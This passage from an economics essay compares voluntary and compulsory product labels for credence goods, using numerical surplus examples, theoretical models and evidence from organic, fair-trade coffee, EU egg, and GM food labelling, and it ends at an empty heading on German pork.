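Nutrition labels were voluntary on most American foods until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made them compulsory. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used labels and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after the change. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, as unravelling predicts for the best products, and most of the fattier dressings did not. But the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, and the fattiest sold significantly less once they had to carry a label.

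If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, the new labels would have given them no reason to stop buying the fattiest ones. Voluntary disclosure had evidently stopped partway down the chain, and cost is not an obvious explanation, since Mathios says sellers in this market could disclose cheaply and credibly. But the drop in sales does not prove that shoppers were credulous, because those who correctly took an unlabelled dressing to be about as fatty as the average unlabelled one would also have turned away from the fattiest when they saw the figures. The labels may also have made some people think about fat for the first time.

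Experience in other industries is similar. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the evidence with a focus on health care, education and finance, and found that unravelling often does not occur. They think this creates a need for third-party disclosure, though not necessarily by governments. The Chicago Board of Trade, for example, set up a wheat grading system in 1848. In 1894 American fire insurers founded a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee, which gave makers of better devices a way to stand out.

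These schemes deal with things an expert can learn by examining the product. *Consumer Reports* can buy a toaster in a shop and test it without asking the manufacturer, but anyone certifying a production method usually needs access to the farm or factory, or at least to its records. Some hospital ratings have a similar problem. Dranove and Jin note that certain rating bodies need data from the hospitals themselves and so depend on their cooperation. Producers with something good to show are the most likely to cooperate. Salad dressing was a relatively easy case for voluntary disclosure because a laboratory can measure its fat content from the bottle.

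A missing label can be easier to interpret for production methods than for fat, because buyers often care about a single distinction, such as whether hens live in cages. Once all the cage-free farmers have labelled their eggs, every unlabelled box comes from caged hens, whereas the unlabelled dressings Mathios studied varied in fat content. A compulsory "from caged hens" label would then inform only the shoppers who had not worked out what a plain box meant. Its effect would depend on how many of them there are and whether they would buy different eggs if they knew.

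## When does a compulsory label do better than a voluntary one?

When there are only two ways to make a good, a label on either kind identifies both. If the law requires a label on eggs from caged hens, a plain box holds cage-free eggs. If cage-free farmers label theirs instead, a plain box holds eggs from caged hens. Shoppers who understand the rule learn the same thing either way, so the choice depends largely on what the labels cost and who pays for them.

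### The cost rule

In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 buyers care about the method. A careful unit costs 5 and a cheap one 2. Total surplus is 450 if buyers can see the method and 300 if they cannot.

Suppose a voluntary certificate costs *k* per careful unit. Careful sellers then charge 5 + *k*, and the buyers who care gain 5 − *k* each. They still choose the careful unit as long as *k* is below 3, because a cheap one would give them a gain of only 2. The fifty certificates cost 50*k*, so total surplus is 450 − 50*k*. Now suppose that the law instead requires a label costing *m* on every cheap unit. Cheap units sell for 2 + *m*, the buyers who don't care gain 4 − *m* each, and total surplus is 450 − 50*m*. So compulsion does better only if

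*m* × number of cheap units < *k* × number of careful units.

If both labels cost 1, the two rules tie at a total surplus of 400, but only when the two groups of buyers are the same size. With 20 buyers who care and 80 who do not, total surplus would be 420 if everyone could see the method for free. Voluntary certificates cost 20 in total and leave 400, while compulsory labels cost 80 and leave 340. With no labels, every unit is made the cheap way and total surplus is 360. Compulsory labels therefore do worse than no labels, because they add 60 to the gains of the buyers who care but take 80 from the others.

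| | Gain to each buyer who cares | Gain to each other buyer | Total if 50 care | Total if 20 care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method visible for free | 5 | 4 | 450 | 420 |
| Voluntary label | 4 | 4 | 400 | 400 |
| Compulsory label | 5 | 3 | 400 | 340 |
| No label | 2 | 4 | 300 | 360 |

When either label costs 1, a compulsory label does better than no label if more than a quarter of buyers care how the good was made, but it does better than a voluntary label only if more than half do. If the share is between a quarter and a half, a government that compared a compulsory label only with no label would choose the compulsory one, even though a voluntary one would do better. For example, if 40 buyers care, the total is 320 with no label, 380 with a compulsory label and 400 with a voluntary one.

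In this example, an overpriced voluntary label does no harm, because nobody buys a certificate that costs more than 3 and the market works as it would without labels. But if a compulsory label costs more than 3 per cheap unit, even buyers who don't care about the method switch to careful units, and the cheap kind disappears as it would under a ban. With 20 buyers who care and 80 who don't, the total would then be only 180.

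The two labels may differ in cost. A certifier has to check a claim that the seller profits from, while nobody has much reason to doubt a seller who admits to using the method buyers dislike. If certification costs 1 per unit and an admission costs 0.1, the compulsory label costs less in total once more than one in eleven units are made the way buyers prefer. But an admission may cost much more than printing the label if a company has to trace its ingredients and keep the two kinds apart to know which packets to label.

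The rule also assumes that buyers correctly infer quality from a missing label, which many players in the laboratory failed to do. When 40 buyers care, the voluntary label is ahead by 400 to 380. But a buyer who assumes an unlabelled unit is of average quality thinks it is worth 7 to her, so she buys it at 2 instead of a certified one at 6. She gains 2 when she could have gained 4. If more than ten of the 40 make this mistake, the compulsory label comes out ahead. The case for a compulsory label can therefore depend as much on how buyers interpret a missing label as on how many of them care.

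### Checking sellers who stay silent

Baksi and Bose (2007), in *Credence Goods, Efficient Labelling Policies, and Regulatory Enforcement*, derive a more general version of the cost rule. In their model, buyers' distaste for the cheap kind varies evenly from 0 to 1. If all labels are truthful, careful sellers should carry the label when the cheap kind's market share under full information is at least

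(2*k* + *m*² − *k*²) ÷ 2(*k* + *m*).

When the two labels cost the same, this threshold is one half, so the kind with the smaller market share should carry the label. When both costs are small, the squared terms hardly matter and the formula reduces to the cost rule.

The squared terms appear because the cost of a label changes what people buy. A certificate fee pushes some borderline buyers towards the cheap kind, while a compulsory label pushes some towards the careful kind. Baksi and Bose's model omits harm to outsiders, but if the cheap method pollutes a river, these shifts are a reason to favour a compulsory label.

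Sellers may also cheat. Under a compulsory label, a plain packet implies that the seller used the careful method, so a cheap producer can deceive buyers by leaving the label off. Somebody therefore has to inspect the sellers of plain packets, and this inspection counts as a cost of the compulsory label. If inspecting a careful unit cost as much as certifying it, and certificates needed no further policing, the compulsory label would always cost more than the voluntary one, because sellers would also have to label the cheap units.

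Certificates need policing too, since a cheap producer can print a fake seal. Baksi and Bose find that a certificate fee makes faking more tempting by raising the price of carefully made units, but also reduces the number of careful sellers to inspect.

In their model, welfare is usually highest under a simpler arrangement, in which sellers label their own goods at almost no cost and the government inspects some of those who claim to use the careful method and fines any who lie. In a numerical example, the cheap kind has 60 per cent of the market under full information, and third-party labels cost 0.1 per unit for the careful kind and 0.01 for the cheap kind. When each inspection costs 5, welfare is 5.16 if sellers label their own goods, 5.15 if a third party labels the cheap kind and 5.13 if it certifies the careful kind. Certification comes out ahead only when inspections are very expensive.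 At 55 each, welfare is 4.945 with certification and 4.94 with sellers' own labels.

These differences are tiny, and the ranking matters more than the figures. When labeling costs sellers nothing and inspectors can catch false claims, it makes no difference whether careful sellers print "careful" or cheap sellers print "cheap". An enforced ban on false claims is then enough, provided that buyers understand what a missing label means. But inspectors can catch false claims only if they can tell which method a seller used, and it is easier to check how hens are kept than how a novel was written.

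### Who pays for the distinction

When 50 buyers care and both labels cost 1 per unit, the total cost is the same under either rule, but different buyers pay it. Only the buyers who care pay for a voluntary label, and only those who don't care pay for a compulsory one.

Kirchhoff and Zago (2001), in *A simple model of voluntary vs mandatory labelling of GMOs*, use this conflict to explain why countries have disagreed about genetically modified (GM) food. In their model, makers of GM-free food pay for monitoring under a voluntary scheme and pass the cost on to their customers. Under a compulsory scheme, the government pays for it out of taxes. In the example of the 100 buyers, suppose a tax of 0.5 on everyone covered the 50 spent on monitoring. The buyers who care would each gain 4.5, up from 4 under the voluntary label, and the others would each gain 3.5, down from 4.

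People who want to avoid GM food can argue that its makers already save on production and should not also gain from the cost of telling GM and non-GM food apart. People who don't mind GM food can reply that those who want the distinction should pay for it. Neither argument depends on which rule costs less overall. Kirchhoff and Zago conclude that compulsory labels suit countries where many buyers are averse to GM food and many producers avoid it. But they assume that the state pays only under the compulsory scheme, which makes that scheme more attractive to buyers who want to avoid GM food. Baksi and Bose instead assume that sellers pay for third-party labels under either rule.

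Whether a compulsory label does better also depends on buyers' incomes. Roe and Sheldon (2007), in *Credence Good Labeling*, model buyers who agree on which good is better but differ in what they can afford. In the model, firms prefer private labels, the average consumer prefers a compulsory label with a high standard, and poor consumers prefer a compulsory label with a low standard.

*The Impacts of Labeling on the Production and Trade*, an earlier conference paper (Roe and Sheldon 2001), presents a related model that helps explain these preferences. Buyers' incomes run evenly from 4 to 10. Without labels, only one firm enters the market, because two firms selling identical ordinary goods would compete until neither could recover its entry costs. The single firm charges 5, which a sixth of the buyers cannot afford, and makes a profit of about 25. With labels, a second firm can enter and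 sell a better good for 3.77. The ordinary good then costs less than half that, and everyone can buy one or the other. The two firms together earn about 18 before labelling fees, so the monopolist has good reason to oppose labels.

In that model, prices depend on how different the two goods are. The better good has a quality of 3.42, compared with 1 for the ordinary one. Lowering the better good's quality to 2 would make the two closer substitutes. By the paper's formulas, the price of the better good would fall to 2.67, and the price of the ordinary one would fall by more than half. This would help poor buyers, who mostly want the ordinary good to be cheap.

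These gains depend on labels bringing in a second firm, so they do not arise where two firms already sell. The official standard can also do harm. Sheldon describes later work in which two countries agree on a single standard for an environmental label. If they set it too high or too low for the firm making the better good to earn a profit, that good disappears. Letting firms use private certificates with a different standard reduces this risk.

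In the 2001 model, the firm that makes the ordinary good never has to buy a label, because buyers assume that an unlabelled good is ordinary. A compulsory label on the ordinary good would be harder on poor buyers, since they would pay for a label meant to serve shoppers who can afford to choose goods by how they were made.

### Labels that lower total surplus

Saak (2011) shows in *A Model of Labeling with Horizontal Differentiation and Cost Variability* that a compulsory label can reduce total surplus even if it costs nothing. The model has one seller who stocks two varieties of a good, such as meat from two countries. Some buyers prefer one variety and some the other. The cost of supplying each varies, and buyers don't know which currently costs the seller less.

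Suppose a shop sells lamb from countries A and B to 100 people. Their tastes range evenly from those who value A's lamb at 10 and B's at 6 to those who value B's at 10 and A's at 6. This month, A's lamb costs the shop 2 and B's costs it 6, but shoppers think the reverse is equally likely, so everyone will pay 8 for unlabelled lamb. The shop sells them all A's lamb without a label and earns 600. Some shoppers get the lamb they prefer and others don't, and on average they gain nothing.

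If the law requires a label of origin, the shop does best by selling A's lamb at 7 to the 75 shoppers who like it most and B's at 9 to the other 25. It makes a profit of 450 and shoppers gain 125, for a total of 575. The total falls by 25 because 25 shoppers now get B's lamb, which costs 4 more to supply than A's but is worth only about 3 more to them on average.

Saak finds that this kind of loss is most likely when costs vary widely and the varieties are of similar quality. If the costs are close, compulsory labels raise total surplus, because most people should then get the variety they prefer. The loss also requires a seller with some power over prices, so it does not arise in the 100-buyer example. Someone who supports labels for consumers' sake may still favor compulsory ones even when total surplus falls. In the lamb example, shoppers gain 125 and the shop bears the whole loss.

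Voluntary labels can also do harm, though not in the example of the 100 buyers, where nobody uses the careful method until there is a label. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim (2019), in *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection*, study producers who cannot change their method and who stay in business without labels because average quality is high enough. In their model, free and perfectly accurate certification raises total surplus because the better goods go to the buyers who value them most, but costly or inaccurate certification may lower it.

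In the earlier case where farmers cannot change their method, 50 careful farmers and 50 who use the cheap method each sell one unit to buyers who all care how it was made. Without labels, every unit sells for 7 and total surplus is 350. Now a certifier offers to verify the method for a fee of 1. A careful farmer with a certificate can sell at 10 and keep 9, so all 50 buy one. Their output does not change, so total surplus falls by the 50 spent on fees, to 300.

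A free test can do harm if it is inaccurate. If it recognises only 45 of the 50 careful farmers, the other five have to sell alongside the cheap farmers, and an unlabelled unit is worth only about 4.5 on average. That doesn't cover the careful farmers' cost of 5, so the five stop producing and total surplus falls by 25. In Creane and colleagues' model, most of the losses come from this collapse of the uncertified market, and relatively little comes from the certifier's fee.

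This weakens the presumption that a voluntary label can do no harm. That presumption is safest when sellers choose their method and would otherwise all choose the cheap one. But this is not an argument for compulsion, because a compulsory label costing 1 per cheap unit would waste as much in the farmers' market as the certificate does.

### Putting a figure on the benefits

To apply any of these comparisons, a government has to estimate what buyers gain from knowing how a good was made. *On Mandatory Labeling, with Special Reference to Genetically Modified Foods* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes four ways US agencies have dealt with the benefits of compulsory labels. Sometimes agencies say they cannot quantify the benefits, or they use break-even analysis to work out how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs. In other cases they predict end results, such as better health or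 money saved, or estimate consumers' willingness to pay for the information.

Break-even analysis at least shows what an agency would have to believe to justify a rule. With 20 buyers who care and 80 who do not, compulsory labels at 1 each cost 80, so each of the 20 would have to gain 4. They gain 3, but an agency that couldn't measure the gain might well find 4 plausible. Predicting end results works better for labels on fat or fuel use than for labels on production methods, because a shopper who switches to cage-free eggs may spend somewhat more without becoming healthier.

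Sunstein considers willingness to pay the best measure of a label's benefits in principle. It can cover whatever matters to the buyer, including moral objections that don't show up in health statistics, and it puts the benefits on the same scale as the costs. It is less reliable when people don't know enough about how the good was made to say what the information is worth to them.

The food economist Lusk, in *The Benefits of Mandatory GMO Labeling*, agrees in principle but warns against treating the premium people would pay for non-GM food as the value of a label. Drawing on work by Foster and Just, he argues that a label has measurable economic value only if it changes what people buy. Someone who would pay a little more for non-GM food, but not the full difference in price, will buy the GM version with or without a label.

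In the example of the 100 buyers, the 50 who care would say in a survey that they would each pay 6 more for a careful unit, or 300 altogether. But seeing the method raises their gains by only 3 each, or 150 altogether, because the careful unit also costs 3 more. If careful units cost 9 to make instead of 5, these buyers would still report a premium of 6, but they would all buy cheap units even with a perfect label, so the label would be worth nothing to them.

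Foster and Just measured the value of information as the amount of money that would compensate someone for continuing to buy what she had bought in ignorance. They studied a milk safety scare in which people had kept drinking contaminated milk because nobody had told them about the contamination. Lusk doubts that the method applies to credence goods. He finds it unclear that a shopper who never learns her food was GM has suffered a loss that calls for compensation.

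This objection seems too strong. Contaminated milk can harm people who never learn what was in it. And if an undiscovered difference in method could never count as a loss, a roaster who sold ordinary coffee as fair trade would not wrong his customers until someone exposed him. Lusk is right, though, that the milk drinkers' loss was to their health, whereas a buyer who cares only about process loses the chance to spend her money in line with her values. Economists can estimate what she would pay for that chance, but the estimate does not show that the law should protect it.

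Lusk also cites a puzzle that Paul Portney published in 1992. The thousand adults of an imaginary town, Happyville, believe that a natural contaminant in their water causes cancer, and each would pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The ten best risk assessors in the world have found no sign that it does, but the residents don't believe them. Measured by willingness to pay, removing the contaminant is worth a million dollars a year, even though it would probably make nobody healthier. Lusk compares this to GM labels, because the scientific consensus is that GM foods pose no extra risk.

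The comparison with Happyville works for preferences that rest on a factual mistake. A shopper who pays extra for coffee because she greatly overestimates how much of the money reaches the grower is much like the town's residents. But a shopper who pays extra for cage-free eggs because she objects to keeping hens in cages may have all her facts right, and the puzzle is no reason to discount what she would pay.

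## What have organic, fair-trade, egg and GM labels done in practice?

Organic and fair-trade labels are voluntary, but the European Union requires sellers to say how laying hens were kept and whether food comes from genetically modified (GM) crops. Both kinds of scheme have run long enough to show whether they change what shoppers buy and how producers work, and whether they increase the choice in shops. A compulsory label can change production but reduce choice, because producers who dislike the label can avoid it by switching methods, and if they all switch, shoppers lose an option.

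### What a seller must do to print "organic"

An American farmer who wants to sell crops as organic must first keep prohibited fertilisers and pesticides off the land for three years. She writes a plan of her methods and materials, and a certifier accredited by the Department of Agriculture reviews it and sends an inspector every year. Much of the inspector's work is checking records, such as comparing the quantity sold with what the fields could have produced. Each year certifiers must also test samples from at least 5 per cent of the businesses they certify. These tests can detect a prohibited pesticide, but they can't prove that a crop was grown organically.

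For food with several ingredients, the wording depends on how much of it is organic by weight, leaving out water and salt.

| Organic share | What the packet may say |
|---|---|
| 100% | "100 percent organic", with the official seal |
| At least 95% | "Organic", with the official seal |
| At least 70% | "Made with organic" followed by up to three ingredients or food groups, without the seal |
| Below 70% | "Organic" only in the list of ingredients |

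The remaining 5 per cent of an "organic" food may contain only substances on an official list. The European Union also sets its main threshold at 95 per cent of the agricultural ingredients. Fixed thresholds create uneven incentives. A biscuit maker gains little on the label by going from 75 per cent organic to 90, but has a strong incentive to go from 94 to 95.

Organic labels change production because farmers must follow the rules to earn the seal. They also widen choice, since conventional food remains on sale beside the organic. It is harder to tell how much shoppers respond to the farming method itself. American sales of certified organic products grew by around 20 per cent a year from 1990 to 2002, but many people buy organic food because they think it is healthier or tastes better. Golan and colleagues describe the federal programme as meant to make organic claims comparable, not to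 persuade more people to buy organic. Fair-trade coffee is a cleaner test of whether buyers care how a good is produced, because growers' pay does not change the taste.

### Fair-trade coffee in 26 supermarkets

Surveys make the demand for fair trade look large. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, cite a 2006 survey in which more than three quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for fair-trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay at least a dollar extra. People may say such things to look good, so Hainmueller and colleagues measured what shoppers bought in 26 New England branches of a large grocery chain.

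One experiment used a store chain's two best-selling fair-trade coffees, which customers scooped from bins. For four weeks, half the stores put a fair-trade label on these bins, while the other half used a label of the same size and colour that showed only the brand. The two groups then swapped labels for another four weeks. Both coffees were certified throughout, so the experiment changed only the information shoppers saw. Sales were almost 10 per cent higher with the fair-trade label.

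But the labelled coffees cost no more than similar coffees without certification, so shoppers could choose fair trade without paying extra. In a second experiment, the stores raised the price of both labelled coffees by a dollar a pound, with a sign linking the increase to fair trade. Sales of the French roast did not fall when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99, but sales of the cheaper blend fell by about 30 per cent when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99. Many of the blend's buyers seem to have switched to a Colombian coffee that still cost $10.99.

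The French roast result is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a fall in sales of up to about 13 per cent. Even that would be mild, since the chain's past promotions suggest that an 8 per cent price rise would normally cut sales of such a coffee by around a third. So some shoppers do pay for fair trade, and they were probably the larger group here, since the French roast usually outsold the blend by almost two to one. But the stores were in areas where more than half of adults had a degree. The experiments also lasted only weeks, and shoppers may feel differently about an extra dollar a pound after a year.

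### How much reaches the growers

A buyer of fair-trade coffee usually wants the growers to be better off, but the label certifies only that an importer paid them by certain rules. The importer must pay a floor price (in Central America, $1.21 a pound until June 2008) or the market price if that is higher. The importer must also pay a premium for community projects, at first 5 cents a pound and later 10. But the rules do not require anyone to buy certified coffee on these terms.

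De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, argue that this gap eats up most of the benefit. When fair-trade prices are attractive, more cooperatives get certified, and each sells a smaller part of its crop as fair trade. They keep joining until

expected value of (share sold as fair trade × price advantage) = cost of certification,

with the advantage and the cost both measured per pound. If the advantage is 10 cents and certification costs 3, joining pays until only 30 per cent of certified coffee finds a fair-trade buyer. After that, the growers' gain has all gone on certification.

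De Janvry and colleagues studied the records of a large association of Guatemalan coffee cooperatives from 1997 to 2009. Some deliveries were split, part sold as fair trade and part as ordinary coffee, so they could compare prices for the same beans. The association had certified all its coffee but never sold more than 28 per cent of it as fair trade. In the price slump of 2001 to 2003, fair-trade coffee fetched about 60 cents a pound more than ordinary coffee. Averaged over all the certified coffee, the advantage was about 10 cents, because the share sold as fair trade fell as low as 13 per cent. After certification costs, growers gained 2.5 cents a pound over the whole period but lost 1.2 cents a pound from 2005 to 2009.

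Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022), in *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, report more favourable results from Costa Rica. Across all the country's coffee mills from 1999 to 2014, certified mills earned more, and were less likely to close, when the market price fell below the floor. In household surveys, farm owners' incomes were 2.2 per cent higher in districts with an average level of certification than they would have been with none. Part of that gain came from the middlemen who transport and sell coffee, who were already richer than the farm owners and whose incomes fell by 2.6 per cent. Unskilled workers, the poorest group in the coffee workforce and 61 per cent of its members, had no detectable gain.

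The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Dragusanu and colleagues estimate that only about 11 per cent of eligible coffee was sold as fair trade, an even lower share than in Guatemala. The gains are also similar in size. De Janvry and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.5 per cent of a typical grower's yearly consumption if the cooperative passes everything on, and 0.6 per cent if it passes on only the usual part of the export price. Both estimates cover only short-run monetary gains and leave out whatever growers gain from credit or long-term contracts.

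So shoppers would be right to think that fair trade helps farm owners a little in bad years, but probably wrong to think that it raises coffee pickers' wages. Mandatory disclosure would not fix this. If the law made every other packet say "not fair trade", demand for fair-trade coffee might rise, but by de Janvry and colleagues' reasoning more cooperatives would then pay to be certified until the gain disappeared again. Organic coffee may escape the problem because organic farming is itself costly, which limits supply. Organic coffee made up less than 4 per cent of the Guatemalan association's volume, and the association sold all of it under the fair-trade label.

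### Egg codes and the cage ban

Since January 2004, nearly every egg sold in the European Union's shops has carried a stamped code whose first digit gives the farming method: 0 for organic, 1 for free range, 2 for barn and 3 for cages. The rest of the code identifies the country and the farm. European rules had already defined voluntary terms such as "free range" in the 1980s, so the mandatory code mainly made sellers disclose that the other eggs came from caged hens.

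In the early 2000s the great majority of the EU's laying hens lived in cages, and by the early 2020s fewer than half did. Most of the shift was to barns. It is hard to tell how much of it the code caused, because the EU phased out bare "battery" cages over the same years. A 1999 directive barred farmers from installing them from 2003 and outlawed the remaining ones from 2012.

The ban alone cannot explain the whole shift, because it still allows "enriched" cages, which have a nest, a perch and somewhat more room. Farmers could comply by buying these cages and keep stamping their eggs with a 3. But the ban also forced farmers to replace their equipment by a fixed date, and a farmer who has to spend the money anyway may as well build a barn if she expects cages to go out of favour. Some countries, including Germany and Austria, went further than the directive, and supermarket chains in several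 countries stopped stocking eggs with a 3.

The code probably helped the supermarkets' boycott, since shoppers and campaigners could easily check the eggs on the shelf, but a chain could have made the same demand in its contracts. Eggs in cakes, pasta and restaurant meals would make a useful comparison, because the ban covers them but the code does not. Cages have lasted longer in that trade, as one would expect if the code mattered. However, voluntary labels would produce the same pattern, because they also work best on eggs sold in their shells.

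The United States has no national rule that egg cartons must disclose the use of cages. Even so, voluntary labels, pledges by restaurant and grocery chains, and state bans raised the cage-free share of the American flock from less than a tenth in the early 2010s to about two fifths by 2024. Europe's egg code may have contributed to the change there, but nobody can isolate its effect from the European totals alone.

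### GM food leaves European shops

GM food reached British shops in 1996 as a tomato purée from California. Its sellers chose to label it as genetically engineered, and it sold well because it was cheaper than ordinary purée. Later that year, environmental groups fiercely opposed shipments of GM soybeans, and the EU made labels compulsory in 1997. Carter and Gruère reported in the magazine *Choices* (2003) that it had become virtually impossible to find a product labelled as containing GM ingredients in European or Japanese shops. *Explaining International Differences in Genetically Modified Food Labeling Regulations* (Gruère, Carter and Farzin, 2004) concludes that compulsory labels had failed in their official purpose of giving consumers a choice.

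On this account, manufacturers expected shoppers to take the label as a warning, so they changed their recipes to stay below the threshold, then 1 per cent of an ingredient. Manufacturers often change their products before shoppers change what they buy. Golan and colleagues report that American companies introduced 5,459 products advertising little or no trans fat between January 2005 and September 2007, although most consumers had not known whether trans fat was good or bad in the run-up to compulsory labelling.

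Retailers had their own reasons to avoid GM ingredients. A spokesman for Britain's Co-operative Group told Just Food, a trade news site, that the chain had none in its own-brand products, and that labels on other companies' brands might encourage shoppers to switch to its own. In the example of the 100 buyers, the cheap kind disappeared once a compulsory label cost more than 3 per unit. Printing a GM label costs almost nothing, but a supermarket that feared protests at its stores could easily decide that the label would cost it more than it saved on soya.

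How much the label contributed to this is uncertain. Europeans had just lived through mad cow disease and did not trust official assurances about food. The EU also approved no new GM crops for several years from 1998. *Rethinking the Regulation of Bioengineered Crops*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, blames pressure on big brands from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. It argues that shoppers themselves never rejected labelled GM food. The success of the tomato purée partly supports that view, though it went on sale before the worst of the controversy. The label did at least help campaigners identify GM products in shops.

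Voluntary labels can also drive unlabelled products out of shops. Golan and colleagues note that it is almost impossible to buy a can of tuna in the United States without a dolphin-friendly label, which is voluntary. This matters if buyers who don't mind the method lose something they wanted. Few people probably missed the unlabelled tuna, but Carter and Gruère (2003), replying to two critics, cite a French study suggesting that some Europeans would buy GM food if it were cheaper.

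The philosophers Robert Streiffer and Alan Rubel objected that choice is not the same as autonomy. A shopper who wants to avoid GM food can do so in a shop that sells none, and a label lets her know that. Carter and Gruère grant that autonomy is a reason to prefer compulsory labels to no labels, but reply that voluntary "non-GM" labels would serve the same shopper and leave the cheaper food on sale for everyone else. That seems right where somebody can check the voluntary labels and enough people want them to make them worth printing.

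Europe's rules did not fully serve shoppers who object to GM methods, either. In 2003 vegetable oil made from GM crops needed no label, nor did cheese made with GM enzymes. The EU has since required labels on oils refined from GM crops, even when no test can find modified DNA in them. But it still exempts meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed, so unlabelled pork often comes from pigs fed GM crops. Germany has a voluntary label, "Ohne Gentechnik" ("without genetic engineering"), that also covers animal feed.

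### Does a compulsory label sound like a warning?

European manufacturers acted on a fear that GM labels would put shoppers off, which economists have since tried to test. Lusk and Rozan (2008), in *Public Policy and Endogenous Beliefs*, argue that people who know little about GM food judge its safety partly from government policy. The law professor Cass Sunstein later made much the same argument against GM labels. He suspected that a compulsory label would lead shoppers to think officials had found something wrong.

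In a passage that Lusk quotes in *Sunstein on GMO labeling*, he and Rozan point out that requiring a GM label can make shoppers more or less worried, depending on what they believed beforehand. Shoppers who thought GM food safe enough to need no label may start to worry when the government requires one, while those who thought it dangerous enough to ban may be reassured that the government only wants a label. In Lusk and Rozan's mail survey, people who believed that the government already required GM labels thought the food less safe and were less willing to eat it. That belief may have caused the worry, but worried people may also be more likely to assume that a rule exists. Their statistical model allows for influence in both directions, though a survey is a weak way to separate the two.

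Vermont provided a better test in July 2016, when it became the only American state to put a compulsory GM label into effect. Packets had to carry the words "produced using genetic engineering" or "partially produced using genetic engineering". A federal law overrode the rule later that month, but many packets kept the labels for months. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country, taken before and after the labels appeared. They report that the labels cut opposition to GM food by 19 per cent.

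Their average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is the most hostile, call for a more cautious reading.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

If the surveys are grouped into those before the labels and those after, opposition in Vermont fell by 0.28 points relative to the rest of the country, or about 8 per cent. The 19 per cent figure comes from a model that gives each place its own trend. Opposition in Vermont had been rising, so that figure measures the labels' effect against a continued rise. By March 2017, opposition in both columns was almost exactly where it had been three years earlier. Much of the drop depends on the high reading of March 2016, just before the labels came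 in, when the law was in the news.

The two columns also come from different questions. Interviewers asked Vermonters by telephone whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply, while other Americans answered an online question about how worried they were that GM food was a health hazard. Kolodinsky and Lusk's method removes any constant gap between answers to the two questions, but it can't correct for differences in how those answers would have changed without the label. Both surveys also measured attitudes rather than purchases. Still, they provide fairly good evidence that a plain factual label did not cause a surge of alarm.

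That is still a problem for the theory that labels warn people off, which Lusk himself had helped to develop. In a Purdue University news release by Wallheimer, he suggests that shoppers may have seen the label on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be fine. Another possible explanation follows from Lusk and Rozan's own reasoning. Vermonters seem to have been unusually hostile to GM food, and a label reassures people who had feared something worse.

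Or perhaps few shoppers looked at the labels. Golan and colleagues mention a marketing experiment in which most participants missed a "GMO" label until the researchers projected it in large letters on a screen. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, neither "contains GMOs" nor "GMO free" significantly affected students' self-reported choices, even among those who noticed the "contains GMOs" label and thought GM food dangerous. If shoppers react so little, European manufacturers may have removed GM ingredients to avoid a backlash that would never have come, though there was no way to find out once the products were gone.

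### "Bioengineered" food in the United States

In 2002 a vice president of General Mills, one of the largest food companies, predicted that compulsory labels would lead American manufacturers to ask suppliers for only non-GM ingredients, as European manufacturers had done. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Consumers Process Information at Heart of Debate Over Labeling* (2002) quotes the executive as saying this would "eliminate choice". When Vermont required labels, General Mills printed them instead of switching to non-GM ingredients. Both General Mills and Campbell's kept labeling voluntarily after the law lapsed.

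The federal law that displaced Vermont's required the Department of Agriculture to write a national standard. The department issued it in 2018, and it became fully mandatory in 2022. GM ingredients have remained in American shops, although they disappeared from European ones. By 2022 much of American processed food contained them, so avoiding the label would have meant rebuilding supply chains for maize, soya and sugar beet.

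The standard was also lenient. It uses the word "bioengineered", while most other countries' labels use some combination of "genetic", "modified" and "organism" (Howell, Newcomb and colleagues, 2025, *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods*). A company could print the statement, use a symbol, or give a code to scan or a number to text. The department also exempted highly refined foods, such as many oils and sugars, if no modified genetic material was detectable in them. GM and non-GM refined sugar are the same substance, so a preference between them is purely about process. The exemption therefore removed disclosure from the foods whose origin shoppers had no other way of knowing.

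Natural and organic grocers sued over the exemption for highly refined foods, together with campaign groups. They lost in a district court in 2022, but a federal appeal court struck down the exemption on 31 October 2025, according to Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025). Daily Intake's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Bioengineered Food Labeling Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025) reports that the judges ruled on a narrow ground: a food in which no modified material can be detected may still legally contain some. The American duty to label therefore still depends on what is in the food, whereas the European duty depends on whether an ingredient came from a modified crop.

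The Ninth Circuit let the word "bioengineered" stand but ruled against USDA on how companies may disclose, as Patel and Luo explain in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*. It sent the provisions on scanned codes and text messages back for review. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA's Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule* reports that the existing rules stay in force while the case returns to the lower court and USDA, so companies' duties did not change immediately. A broader rule could cover a great many more products.

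A broader rule might tell shoppers little that they can't already learn. Those who want to avoid GM food can buy organic, which excludes it, or look for a voluntary non-GM label. But voluntary labels can mislead. Golan and colleagues describe a wheat cereal that advertised "no genetically engineered ingredients" when no food contained GM wheat, so every rival could have made the same claim. The maker dropped the claim after a consumer group complained.

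### German pork

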